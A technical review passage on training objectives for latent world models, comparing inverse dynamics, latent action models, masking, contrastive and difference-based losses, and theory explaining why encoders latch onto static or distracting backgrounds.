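The proofs concern a finite set of codes, whereas most current world models use continuous latents. Some models from 2026 add inverse dynamics to latent prediction mainly to prevent collapse. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train on

L = ‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

where h is a network that guesses the action. If the latent is constant, h can only guess the average action, so its error equals the variance of the actions.

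They tested distraction in a simple world of coloured dots. When the agent moved one dot and another moved at random, the latent varied in only two directions, as many as the controllable dot has coordinates. In another test, the agent could move a triangle but not turn it. A decoder trained afterwards drew a round blur in the right place, because the latent had kept the triangle's position but lost its orientation.

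Ivashkov and colleagues point out that the random dot is also hard to predict, so storing it would increase the prediction loss. This argument depends on the dot moving erratically. It jumps by up to 16 pixels on a canvas 64 pixels wide. Based on the stated ranges, its current position explains only about 42% of the variance in its next position, compared with 81% for the distractor in Huang's linear system. A smoothly moving film would add much less to the prediction loss, so the model would be less likely to leave it out.

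They also compared their model with LeWorldModel, which has a Gaussian term instead of the action loss. The two did about equally well on three two-dimensional planning tasks. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the inverse-dynamics model succeeded 84% of the time and LeWorldModel 59%. But λ had to range from 0.1 to 30 between tasks, and the best value for one task made the model almost useless on another.

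*No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, 2026) replaces the squared error with a matching task. The network must pick the true action from the N actions in a batch. If the latent is constant, the loss can't fall below log N, the value for random guessing. The weight of this loss was the same for every task. On a two-link arm task, a model with the squared-error loss succeeded 68% of the time in one run, but collapsed and scored below 14% in the other two. The matching version scored between 64% and 70.5% in all three runs.

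The table shows its average success rate in per cent, next to their own runs of LeWorldModel.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Matching the action |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 85.5 | 90.7 |
| Two-link arm | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 93.2 | 86.7 |
| Moving a cube | 66.2 | 78.8 |
| Cube, drawer, window and buttons | 58.0 | 80.0 |

Random actions succeeded about 52% of the time on the last task, and LeWorldModel did barely better, so the gap there is less impressive than it looks.

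Inverse dynamics can lose information about things that are both controllable and relevant, such as the orientation of the T-shaped block. A linear probe for the orientation had an R² of 0.79 with LeWorldModel but 0.51 with action matching. Ivashkov and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.93 to 0.66, although a small neural network could still recover much of the orientation from their latent. The agent can turn the block and has to turn it correctly, but most of its movements don't touch the block, so the orientation seldom helps to guess the action.

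Both models predict actions only from neighbouring latents, so they can give distinct states the same code. The prediction loss separates some of these states, including those on the rail, but not all. When both of the cart's loops have two stops, L2 and R2 can share a code without increasing either loss, because both lead to the depot and neither comes directly after the turn. Predicting the turn from two steps later would separate them. Ivashkov and colleagues suggest multi-step objectives for future work.

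A network can also predict the action without using what changed. If the arm usually moves left when it is on the right side of the desk, its position alone is a good predictor. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) therefore predicts the action only from the difference zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, so the latent has to represent the movement itself.

The planning tasks used by both Ivashkov and colleagues and Boylan and Hokamp have no video in the background, so success rates on them are little evidence of how well a model handles distractors. Byrd and colleagues did study distractors. They use the inverse-dynamics loss to divide the latent into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and report that this makes the model more robust than adding the same loss to an undivided latent.

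## Guessing actions from unlabelled video

Latent action models learn from video that has no record of actions. They compress the change between two frames into a small code, which is meant to correspond to the action that caused the change. But a noisy television in the scene also changes between frames, so the code can encode those changes too.

### Two networks and a small code

Most of these models build on LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023). An inverse model h sees both frames and outputs the code c. A forward model f then has to rebuild the second frame from the first frame and the code:

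cₜ = h(oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

L = ‖f(oₜ, cₜ) − oₜ₊₁‖²

The two networks train together. If the code were large enough, h could copy the second frame into it, so LAPO allows the code only a limited number of discrete values. The arm's motor command would be a very compact description of what changed, and Schmidt and Jiang hypothesize that a tight limit makes the code resemble that command.

A robot can then learn from video in three stages:

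1. The two networks train on video without action labels.
2. The inverse model assigns a code to every pair of frames, and a policy learns to predict that code from the first frame alone.
3. A small decoder learns to turn codes into real actions, using a few recordings in which the actions are known.

On the 16 ProcGen games, the policy matched an agent trained from scratch for 4 million steps, even though the decoder was given fewer than 256 labelled steps.

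Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) used the same idea in *Genie* to make video playable. They trained on 30,000 hours of footage from platform games and limited the code to eight values. A person can choose one of the eight at each frame, and a separate dynamics model generates the next frame to match. Each value had roughly the same effect across different starting images.

### What the code has to carry

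Without a code, the forward model's best guess is the average of all the frames that could follow the first one. The code can improve this guess only by supplying information that can't be predicted from the first frame. This includes whether the arm will move left or right, but also the next picture on the television. If the screen covers more pixels than the arm, a code for "the screen went dark" removes more error than a code for "the arm moved left".

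Persistence therefore has the opposite effect here to its effect in latent prediction. A paused picture needn't enter the code, because the first frame already shows it, but static is entirely new in every frame, so it competes with the action for space in the code. The drifting television in the linear system had a variance of 4, of which only 0.76 was new at each step.

Schmidt and Jiang noticed a mild version of this in games where the camera follows the player. Each movement reveals parts of the level that the first frame didn't show, and the code has to describe them. In those games, the codes for a single action tended to split into scattered groups.

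In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove for linear models that the best code always depends on the next state of the background, as long as the background can alter the observation in every direction. They also tested LAPA, a latent action model for robots, on recordings of a robot arm and on edited copies in which a different robot makes the same movements. They computed a code from a first frame showing the original robot and a second frame showing the substitute. Given this code and the same first frame, the forward model produced an image of the substitute. The image was 1.9 decibels worse than an ordinary reconstruction when compared with the substitute's next frame, but 7.3 decibels worse when compared with the original robot's. The movement was the same in both recordings, so the code must have carried the robot's appearance.

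A robot's make stays the same throughout a real video, so this input is unusual. But it shows that a model can reconstruct frames well using a code that contains much more than the action. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) therefore treats accurate reconstruction as weak evidence that a code captures control.

### When the code matches the action

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, make both networks linear and assume that changes simply add up:

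o′ = o + q + ε

Here q is the change that the action causes, and ε is everything else that changes. If neither depends on the first frame, the loss becomes

L = E‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖²

where D turns the change into a code and B turns the code back into a change. This is the loss of a linear autoencoder applied to changes instead of images, so the code keeps the principal components of the changes, whatever caused them.

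Suppose an observation is two numbers, the arm's position and the screen's brightness, and the code is one number. At each step the arm moves by a random amount with variance 1, and the brightness changes by a random amount with variance 0.25. A code that stores the arm's movement leaves an error of 0.25, and one that stores the brightness change leaves an error of 1. Minimizing the error therefore makes the code match the action, even though the training data has no action labels.

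Now suppose the standard deviation of the brightness change is 2. Storing the arm's movement leaves an error of 4, while storing the brightness change still leaves 1, so the code stores the brightness change instead. If the arm moves from 3 to 4 while the brightness falls from 10 to 8, the code is −2 and the rebuilt observation is (3, 8). The supposed action now describes only the television, so a policy that imitates it learns nothing about moving the arm.

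Zhang and colleagues found the same switch in simulations with eight dimensions of action and eight of noise. A larger code doesn't solve the problem, because the extra capacity is used for the noise before the action. Sensor noise that is equally strong in every direction does much less harm, since it raises the variance of all directions by the same amount and so doesn't change their order by variance.

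Expert demonstrations also cause a problem, according to the analysis. If an expert always moves the arm towards the block, the forward model can predict that movement from the first frame, and the code needn't include it. Only the unpredictable part of the expert's behaviour still competes with the television's changes for space in the code, and it may well be the smaller of the two. Zhang and colleagues recommend more random data where possible, although the policy is supposed to imitate skilled demonstrations.

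Action labels can correct the code. For pairs of frames that have labels, Zhang and colleagues add a second loss, the error in predicting the true action from the code. In the two-number example with the loud television, a code for the brightness can't predict the action at all, so its label error is the full 1. If the label loss has weight w, the total loss is 4 for storing the arm and 1 + w for storing the television, so storing the arm gives the lower loss once w exceeds 3. A few labels can be enough because the same encoder processes labelled and unlabelled frames. In the simulation, labelling 1% of the data made the model succeed despite loud noise. The proof is more limited because it assumes that noise and action change the observation in perpendicular directions, and it covers only the limit in which the label loss dominates.

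### Training with 2.5% of the labels

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested deep networks on four tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with 60 background videos, a shaking camera and changing colours as distractors. They collected 5,000 expert recordings for each task and measured each policy's score relative to that of a policy trained on all the true actions. With distractors, LAPO did worse than a policy trained to imitate only the few labelled recordings.

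They first tried to improve the code without labels. Their model, LAOM, differs from LAPO in several ways:

- The inverse model compares frames up to ten steps apart, which halved the probe's error in recovering the true action.
- The code has 8,192 numbers instead of 128, which reduced the error by another factor of 2.5.
- The forward model predicts the next latent instead of the next image, and random changes to the images keep training stable.

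Together with removing the discrete codes, these changes reduced the probe error by a factor of eight but at most doubled the policy's score. The size of the code explains much of the gap. A code of 8,192 numbers is two-thirds the size of a 64 by 64 colour image. It includes the action because it has room for almost everything that changes, so the policy has to imitate the background as well. Shrinking the code doesn't help, because the background may be easier to encode than the action. Nikulin and colleagues therefore advise against discrete codes for real-world video, contrary to LAPO's original reasoning.

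Nikulin and colleagues then used the labels earlier in training. The usual procedure saves them for the decoder in the third stage, but LAOM can also learn to predict them while it learns its codes. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, the average score rose to 0.44. The paper reports this as a 4.2-fold improvement in its abstract and a 4.3-fold improvement in its introduction. The labels also made smaller codes practical. Shrinking the codes from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them.

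The labels help a lot, but a score of 0.44 is still less than half of what full labels achieve. When the labelled recordings came from a different robot than the unlabelled video, the result was no better than imitating the labelled recordings alone. Nikulin and colleagues also trained a decoder on LAOM's image latents, and it could reconstruct the background video even when LAOM had been trained with labels. The labels had improved the code for the change between frames, but the latent for each frame still contained the background. An encoder trained only on multi-step inverse dynamics left the background out.

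### Limiting the loss to the agent

MaskLAM, the method of Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, keeps pixel reconstruction but counts errors only on the agent:

L = ‖M ⊙ (f(oₜ, cₜ) − oₜ₊₁)‖² / ‖M‖₁

The mask M is 1 on the agent's pixels in the second frame and 0 elsewhere, and ‖M‖₁ is the number of pixels it covers. In the two-number example, the mask removes the television's brightness from the loss, so storing the arm's movement leaves no error, however much the brightness varies.

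The masks come from SAM 2.1, a general-purpose segmentation model. A person draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM tracks the agent through the rest of the video. Both networks still receive the whole image, with the mask as an extra channel, so they can use surroundings that affect the agent's movement.

Fechner and colleagues tested the method on the same four control tasks, using four background videos, and on ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks, using 90. The table shows the results with distractors. Probe error is relative to the variance of the true actions, and a score of 1 matches the expert's performance. LAOF adds a masked loss on optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel), and LAPO-Slots first divides the scene into objects.

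| Model | Control Suite, probe error | Control Suite, return | Meta-World, probe error | Meta-World, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| LAOF | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| LAPO-Slots | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| MaskLAM, SAM masks | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| MaskLAM, exact masks | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| LAOM with labels | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

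MaskLAM recovers the actions about as well as the model with labels, or better. On the Control Suite, its return is still a third lower than that model's, although Fechner and colleagues conclude that it closes the gap. They suspect that a code trained on true actions works better once the policy reaches situations the expert never reached. Distractors don't explain all of MaskLAM's gain over LAPO, because without them LAPO's return was still only 0.24, against 0.51 for MaskLAM with exact masks.

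The masks don't need to be precise. Shrinking or expanding them by up to three pixels left the probe error below that of LAPO, LAOF and LAPO-Slots on Meta-World. When Fechner and colleagues removed only the masked loss, the error more than doubled.

The visualisations show which parts of the image influence the code. On the cheetah task, these are in the background video for LAPO, while for MaskLAM they cover the cheetah's body and the ground where its feet touch, some of which is outside the mask. This suggests that LAPO's code includes background detail, and that MaskLAM's mostly leaves it out because reconstructing it no longer reduces the loss. However, the visualisations don't show what information the code contains.

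Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, measured the codes' contents more directly. A linear probe on LAPO's code recovered up to 79% of the variance in the spatial pattern of background change. They also froze the motion of either the background or the agent and recorded how much the code changed. Freezing the background accounted for 76% of the two changes combined in LAPO, 40% in LAOM, 25% in LAOM with 128,000 labels, and 19% in MaskLAM.

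### What masks and labels cost

Someone has to decide what the agent is before masking it, which is easy for one robot on a desk but harder for a home video with three people in it. If the mask covers only the arm, training doesn't correct the forward model's predictions of the block, so the model would be a poor world model for pushing blocks. A mask also can't remove distractions that fall on the agent itself. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, give the example of changing light, which alters the arm's colour inside the mask. Xie and colleagues found that recolouring only the agent changed MaskLAM's representation by an average of 9% of the difference between two random frames.

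With action labels, nobody has to outline anything, but there may be no practical way to get labels for videos of people going about their day. Misra and colleagues' lower bound suggests that some information of this kind is needed in the worst case, so the other remedies from 2026 mostly replace it with assumptions or knowledge from another model.

Nikulin and colleagues (2026) first showed that the fault lies in LAPO's training target. They rendered every scene twice, with and without a background video, and gave LAPO the distracting version as input but the clean version as its target. LAPO then did as well as a model trained entirely on clean scenes. Real videos have no clean version, so they instead used the internal features of a vision-language model as the target, after prompting it to ignore the background and focus on the arm and the relevant object. This raised the success rate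 on Meta-World by up to six times, with only 16 labelled recordings per task for the decoder. But the results depended heavily on the choice of model and prompt, and some newer models did worse than older ones. The researchers also selected the settings by checking the codes against true actions.

Lee and colleagues recommend features from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, because the background affects them less than it affects raw pixels. In Nikulin and colleagues' comparison, DINOv2 and CLIP produced the worst codes of the pretrained models. Both encoders may pick out objects well, but neither has information about which object the robot controls.

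Another of Lee and colleagues' remedies uses two recordings of the same movement against different backgrounds. The code from one recording has to help rebuild the next frame of the other, so encoding changes in the first recording's background does not help. They also analyse targets that barely depend on the background, and count optical flow among them. A moving film in the background has optical flow of its own, so including flow is doubtful in that case. When Xie and colleagues added a flow target to LAOM, the code predicted the true actions better, but the share of the code's response due to the background rose slightly, from 40% to 44%.

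Xie and colleagues' own model needs no masks or labels. It compresses each frame into a small vector that must identify that frame among its neighbours in the same video. The model can use any part of the image to make the match. The arm's posture helps because it differs from frame to frame, but a sofa that appears in every frame does not, even if the camera moves. The background's share of the response fell to 9%. With 32 labelled recordings for the decoder, the average return over the four control tasks was 0.37, compared with 0.21 for MaskLAM and 0.41 for LAOM with 128,000 labels. The method assumes that the agent's changes are more distinctive than the background's, but a television that cuts to a new scene at every frame would also identify the frame very well.

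In ordinary internet video, it isn't clear what the code should leave out. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained a model on a large collection of YouTube videos. In such videos, leaves moving in the wind are noise, but a man walking into a room is arguably an action, though not the camera wearer's. Continuous codes with a penalty on their information could represent his entrance, which discrete codes couldn't do properly, and the model could transfer such an entrance to a different video. They then trained a small controller to translate known robot commands into codes, and the model planned robot tasks nearly as well as models trained with action labels. A code used this way can also describe other people's movements, provided the controller learns which codes correspond to the robot's own commands.

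## A background that stays still

A paused television is harmless to a latent action model but is about the worst background for a world model trained by latent prediction. In the linear worked example, the loss for storing a feature fell as its persistence rose. A paused picture has a persistence of 1, so storing it gives a loss of zero, compared with 0.0199 for storing the arm.

VICReg and LeWorldModel's Gaussian term don't prevent this, because they measure the spread of the latents over a batch of images from many episodes. If each episode has a different picture, latents that store only the picture are well spread over the batch, even though they never change while the robot moves.

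### A dot on a noisy square

Sobal and colleagues tested this in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* using videos of one blurred dot in a square image 28 pixels wide. Each action moved the dot by up to 14% of the image's width. The background was either random pixels or a small photograph, and it either changed at every frame or stayed the same for all 17 frames.

They trained each model on a million videos, with 512 numbers in the latent. They then encoded only the first frame, predicted the other 16 latents from the actions, and used a linear probe to read the dot's position at each step. Two of the models used latent prediction, one with VICReg's penalties and the other with SimCLR's contrastive loss, which requires the predicted latent to resemble the true next latent more than it resembles latents from other episodes.

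When the background changed at every frame, all the methods found the dot. Latent prediction worked with the settings chosen for clean videos, while reconstruction needed new ones. When the background stayed fixed, both latent-prediction models failed to find the dot, although Sobal and colleagues had tried 100 settings for each type and level of noise. Reconstruction still found it when the noise was up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot, probably because a representation of 512 numbers can hold most of a 784-pixel image. Inverse dynamics found the dot in every condition.

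A second experiment used only three dots, each in its own colour channel, with no noise. The first dot followed the actions, the second moved at random, and the third stayed still within each episode but changed place between episodes. The table shows the error in each dot's position as a fraction of the image's width.

| Training | Controlled dot | Random dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the centre) | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |
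| None (random network) | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Latent prediction, VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Latent prediction, SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |

With VICReg, the model located the controlled dot less accurately than a random network did. With SimCLR, the errors for the controlled dot and the random dot were equal. The random dot's motion is unpredictable, and even a model trained directly on the dots' positions had an error of 0.180 for it. The SimCLR latent therefore probably recorded roughly where both moving dots started, without the predictor using the actions to update the controlled dot's position.

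Inverse dynamics failed in the opposite way and lost the still dot. Of these methods, only reconstruction kept both the controlled dot and the still one.

### Why copying the background is enough

Sobal and colleagues explain the failure with an encoder that copies background pixels into the latent and a predictor that returns its input unchanged, f(z, a) = z. Together they reach the lowest possible total loss, because the prediction error, variance penalty and covariance penalty are all zero. The pixels never change within an episode, so the predictor makes no error. They differ between episodes, which satisfies the variance term, and random pixels are independent of one another, which satisfies the covariance term.

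But other encoders might do equally well. Except at the walls, the dot moves by exactly the commanded distance, so its next position is perfectly predictable too. *H-JEPA* (2026) objects that the argument shows only that a bad encoder can reach zero loss, not that the objective favors it. The paper sets out to prove a stronger version that doesn't assume Gaussian noise or a predictor that returns its input.

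Training probably favours the background because it is easier to learn. Predicting the dot requires the encoder to find it and the predictor to learn what the actions do. Until then, any latent that tracks the dot adds to the loss, while a latent that copies the background adds almost nothing, even at the start of training.

Even a small background can cause this. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) describes a result from "The obsessed encoder", a 2026 post by the Enigma Team. A small pattern added to the observations took over most of the latent when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but the model ignored the pattern when it changed at every observation.

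In *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026), Gulati and Nemenman found the same failure in two other contrastive models, on simulated and experimental data. They conclude that the objective causes the failure, not the architecture. In their account, the models encode the noise because it varies between recordings, which gives them something to predict, and persists within a recording, which makes the prediction easy.

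### Pong without the ball

*MotionJEPA* tests whether a moving object can disappear from the latent even when the latent has many more dimensions than it needs. In its version of Pong, the agent moves both bats, the ball moves fast and the score changes slowly. Six numbers describe everything in a frame except speeds, and the latent has 192 dimensions. Karmann, Li and colleagues trained each model on ten million random episodes and then fitted a deep nonlinear probe. In the table, 0 is a perfect reading and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

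| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, usual settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With its usual settings, LeWorldModel kept information about the score and lost everything else. The untrained encoder held much more information about the ball and the bats, so training had removed some of it. In another game, where a dinosaur jumps over a cactus, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then rose back to 1.0 by step 20,000. Nothing in the training loss indicated a problem.

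Tuning fixed most of the problem in Pong, but in a golf game with moving obstacles on a wooden floor, the tuned model still lost the obstacles and nearly all of the ball (errors of 1.00 and 0.91), while recording the wood fairly well (0.11). *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure, called "physical representation laziness", in models like LeWorldModel. It occurs particularly in fast-changing environments, even when regularization has prevented complete collapse.

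One possible fix is to require the latents to spread out over time within an episode, instead of across episodes. This creates the opposite problem, because the model can then miss features that stay constant within an episode. In the dinosaur game, a tuned model of this kind recorded the dinosaur and the cactus almost perfectly (errors of 0.003 and 0.005) but lost the colour of the sky (1.004). Measuring the spread over episodes and time together worked very well in Pong after tuning, but left errors of up to 0.38 in the golf game.

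MotionJEPA instead subtracts each frame from the next one. A second encoder e_d turns the difference image into a code, and a network g has to predict this code from the two ordinary latents:

dₜ = e_d(oₜ₊₁ − oₜ)

L_diff = ‖g(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − dₜ‖²

Anything that stays still disappears from the difference image. A Gaussian term keeps the code d from becoming constant, so d has to describe something that moved, and the two latents then have to contain that information. The method resembles inverse dynamics but uses the visible change in place of the action. It needs no action labels, and it also captures the ball, which the agent doesn't control directly.

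Sobal and colleagues suggested using image differences as the model's input, but warned that this could throw away useful parts of the background. MotionJEPA uses image differences only as a training target. The encoder still receives the whole image, and the original Gaussian term still encourages it to store things that don't move.

Karmann and colleagues then put a wooden texture behind four simulated planning tasks. Each episode used a different crop of the texture, which stayed fixed for the whole episode. The table shows the average success rate in per cent for goals 25 and 50 steps away.

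| Model | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 20.4 | 11.8 |
| LeWorldModel, spread measured over episodes and time | 41.7 | 31.9 |
| Inverse dynamics | 77.2 | 59.3 |
| MotionJEPA | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics | 86.4 | 71.6 |

Removing the Gaussian term on the ordinary latent lowered MotionJEPA's 25-step average to 65.4%, so storing what stays still was useful too. The averages also include one hard task, pushing a T-shaped block to a goal 50 steps away, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time.

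All of these backgrounds were still. Subtraction doesn't remove a film playing in the background, so MotionJEPA's code for changes may mostly encode the film's motion, as the codes of latent action models did.

### Comparing frames from the same episode

SimCLR failed in the dot experiment because its negative examples came from other episodes. If each episode has its own background, a model can pick out the right latent by matching the background. Gulati and Nemenman address this by drawing negative examples from the same recording, where the background is identical in every frame and so can't help the model identify the right latent.

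In *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to robots. They first measured the damage with a task in which an arm moves a cube. In a second version, they replaced everything more than a metre from the camera with a random photograph, which stayed fixed during each episode. The arm, the cube and their movements were the same in both versions.

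LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 74% to 52%. When a small network estimated the arm's position from the latent, its error rose from 2.7 cm with the original background to 13.0 cm with the photographs. For the cube, the error rose from 1.3 cm to 10.5 cm. Chen and colleagues call this static collapse.

Their extra loss works as follows:

1. For each step, the model encodes the true next frame and six other frames from the same episode.
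2. It computes how each candidate's latent differs from the present one, zⱼ − zₜ, and compares this with the predicted change, ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ. More similar directions give a candidate a higher probability pⱼ.
3. A separate network estimates the optical flow from the present frame to each candidate. The more a candidate's flow resembles that of the true next frame, the higher its target probability qⱼ.
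4. Training minimises −Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ, which brings the two sets of probabilities together.

The targets depend on flow because some of the other frames may show nearly the same movement as the true one. Treating all the other frames as equally wrong would push apart latents that should be close.

With this loss, the success rate was 76% on the original background and 78% with the photographs. On LIBERO-Object, a set of tasks with several objects on a table, it rose from 14% to 54%. LIBERO-Object has no added background, but Chen and colleagues think the objects the robot doesn't touch have the same effect. An ordinary contrastive loss with the same seven candidates reached only 56% with the photographs and 34% on LIBERO-Object, so much of the gain comes from the flow-based targets.

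The method has a less clear advantage over other remedies. Inverse dynamics also reached 78% with the photographs, but only 40% on LIBERO-Object. A model built on a frozen, pretrained image encoder did best on LIBERO-Object, at 68%, although it took about 100 times as long to plan. Chen and colleagues also assume the background is still, because optical flow from a moving background would distort the targets.

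### Choosing features as a set

In the explanations so far, whether a feature is selected depends only on how slowly it changes or how well it predicts itself. Levy and colleagues argue that latent prediction selects a set of features together, because one feature can help predict another.

Let S be a set of features, Yₜ(S) their values at time t, and Xₜ the full observation. The term that prevents collapse fixes the distribution of the latent, and therefore how much information it holds. Levy and colleagues consider only sets that contain exactly this much information. They prove that an ideally trained encoder stores the set with the largest value of

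I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

This is the mutual information between the features' present and next values, or how much knowing the present values reduces uncertainty about the next ones. They call the chosen set the predictive closure.

The proof starts from the prediction loss, which is kv if each of the k latents has error variance v. If the errors areGaussian, the uncertainty about the next latent, given the present one, is (k/2) log(2πev) plus a constant for rounding. Since the total information in the latent is fixed, the mutual information between the two latents rises whenever v falls. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising the mutual information. If the errors aren't Gaussian, a lower loss only raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

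Maximising the mutual information is also the same as minimising the sum of two terms:

H(Yₜ₊₁(S) | Xₜ) + I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁(S) | Yₜ(S))

The first is the aleatoric uncertainty, which measures how uncertain the next values would be even for a model given the whole present image. The second is the predictive leakage, which measures how much the parts of the image that the latent leaves out would have helped predict those values.

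Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a cyclist at a traffic light. To put numbers on their example, suppose the latent can hold two bits. At each step, the light is equally likely to be red or green, independently of earlier steps. If it is green, the cyclist rides at the next step, and if it is red, the cyclist stops. Two shop signs, unrelated to the traffic, are each either lit or dark, and each has an 85% chance of staying the same from one step to the next.

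| Features in the latent | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Sum, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclist and one sign | 0.61 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Light and one sign | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Both signs | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |

Neither the light nor the cyclist can be predicted from its own past. Whether the cyclist is riding now reveals only what the light was a step ago. Ranking features one at a time would therefore keep the two signs instead. But the light makes the cyclist perfectly predictable, so the light and cyclist together have the lowest sum, and the latent keeps them.

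If each sign had a 90% chance of staying as it is, the signs' sum would fall to 0.94 and they would displace the light and the cyclist, even though the traffic hadn't changed. Two advertising screens that never change would have a sum of zero and displace everything else, which agrees with the earlier results on fixed backgrounds. If the features evolve independently, the theory reduces to judging each feature separately. It also predicts that the latent will drop an unpredictable cue that affects only the reward, as in Pendharkar's experiment, because such a cue doesn't help to predict anything else in the image.

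Pong is a harder case for the theory. Levy and colleagues argue that a fast ball is more uncertain from one step to the next than a slowly changing score. But the game is deterministic, and the predictor receives several past latents and the actions, so an ideal model could forecast the ball. LeWorldModel lost information about the ball with one group of settings and recovered most of it with another. This suggests that difficult training was at least part of the cause, which the theory doesn't cover because it describes only the best possible encoder.

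### Testing the traffic light

Levy and colleagues tested their predictions on collages of small photographs, using a latent of three numbers so that the features had to compete. They measured how accurately probes could predict from the latent which photographs were present, where guessing is right 50% of the time.

The first collage had two photographs and a small patch that served as the light. At each step a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability q, the light determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. The light was always a fresh coin toss, but the probe read it more accurately as q increased. Levy and colleagues call this cross-subsidy. Storing the light adds one bit of uncertainty, but it also helps predict the photographs, which offsets part or all of that bit.

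The second collage paired photograph A with B and C with D. Within each pair, a photograph could be copied to its partner's position in the next frame. Increasing the probability that C would be copied to D's position from 0.6 to 1 raised that pair's average copying probability from 0.75 to 0.95, while the average for A and B stayed at 0.8. The latent shifted from A and B towards C and D, even though A and B were as predictable as before.

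Predictability didn't help a group that was too large. When Levy and colleagues enlarged the second group from 2 photographs to 16, keeping the average chance of copying the same, the latent stored each one less well. With 16, it stored A and B better, although they were less predictable. This result is less certain than the others because the gain for A and B was within the margin of error with one of three alternative settings.

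The theory also predicts that researchers can strengthen one feature by training on another. Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing C alone. When they gave this loss the largest weight, the probe could read D almost as accurately as C, although the model never had to reconstruct D. Similarly, a loss on an object's speed might help a robot's latent store the object's position.

Levy and colleagues also gave C directly to the predictor as an extra input. This usually strengthened D, but it weakened D when C was least often copied to its position. It also strengthened A and weakened B, which the theory can't explain because it assigns a value only to the pair. If the extra input is an action, the same reasoning suggests that latents will favour what the agent can influence, but they haven't tested this with real actions.

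These experiments mostly show the direction of each effect, not its size. Most had three runs per setting, and the reconstruction experiment had one. A latent of three numbers forces a competition for space that may be much weaker in a latent of 192, and nobody has measured how large these effects are in natural video.

### When latent prediction recovers everything

In some worlds, latent prediction can be proved to keep every variable. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study the method from which LeWorldModel takes its Gaussian term. LeJEPA pulls the latents of two related images together while keeping the distribution of latents Gaussian:

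minimise E‖z′ − z‖², with z ~ N(0, I)

Here z and z′ could be the latents of two consecutive frames. The theorem assumes that the world consists of N independent variables s, each with a Gaussian distribution, that all change according to

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise. All N variables have the same persistence ρ, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. An unknown and possibly very complicated process turns them into images without losing any information. The latent has exactly N numbers, and training reaches the best possible solution.

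Under these assumptions, the lowest possible loss is 2(1 − ρ)N, and an encoder reaches it only if z = Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection. A linear probe can then recover every variable perfectly. A planner that measures distances between latents also chooses the same actions as one that measures distances between the true variables, because rotations and reflections don't change distances.

The proof works because distortions are less persistent than the variables themselves. Any function of a Gaussian variable is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree d has a persistence of ρᵈ. With ρ = 0.9, the persistence is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and about 0.73 for the cubic. Storing anything but the linear part therefore increases the loss.

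A fixed background breaks this argument, because if ρ = 1, ρᵈ is also 1. The encoder can fill one latent after another with distorted copies of the same picture, each as persistent as the original. Features that change slowly cause a similar problem. If a score has a persistence of 0.999 and a ball 0.9, 105 different functions of the score are more persistent than the ball. This may help explain why 192 numbers weren't enough for Pong, although the calculation only requires the latents to be uncorrelated, and LeWorldModel's Gaussian term is stricter.

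Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that don't change over time, only Gaussian variables guarantee that every best solution is linear. If training comes close to a best solution, the error in the recovered variables is correspondingly small.

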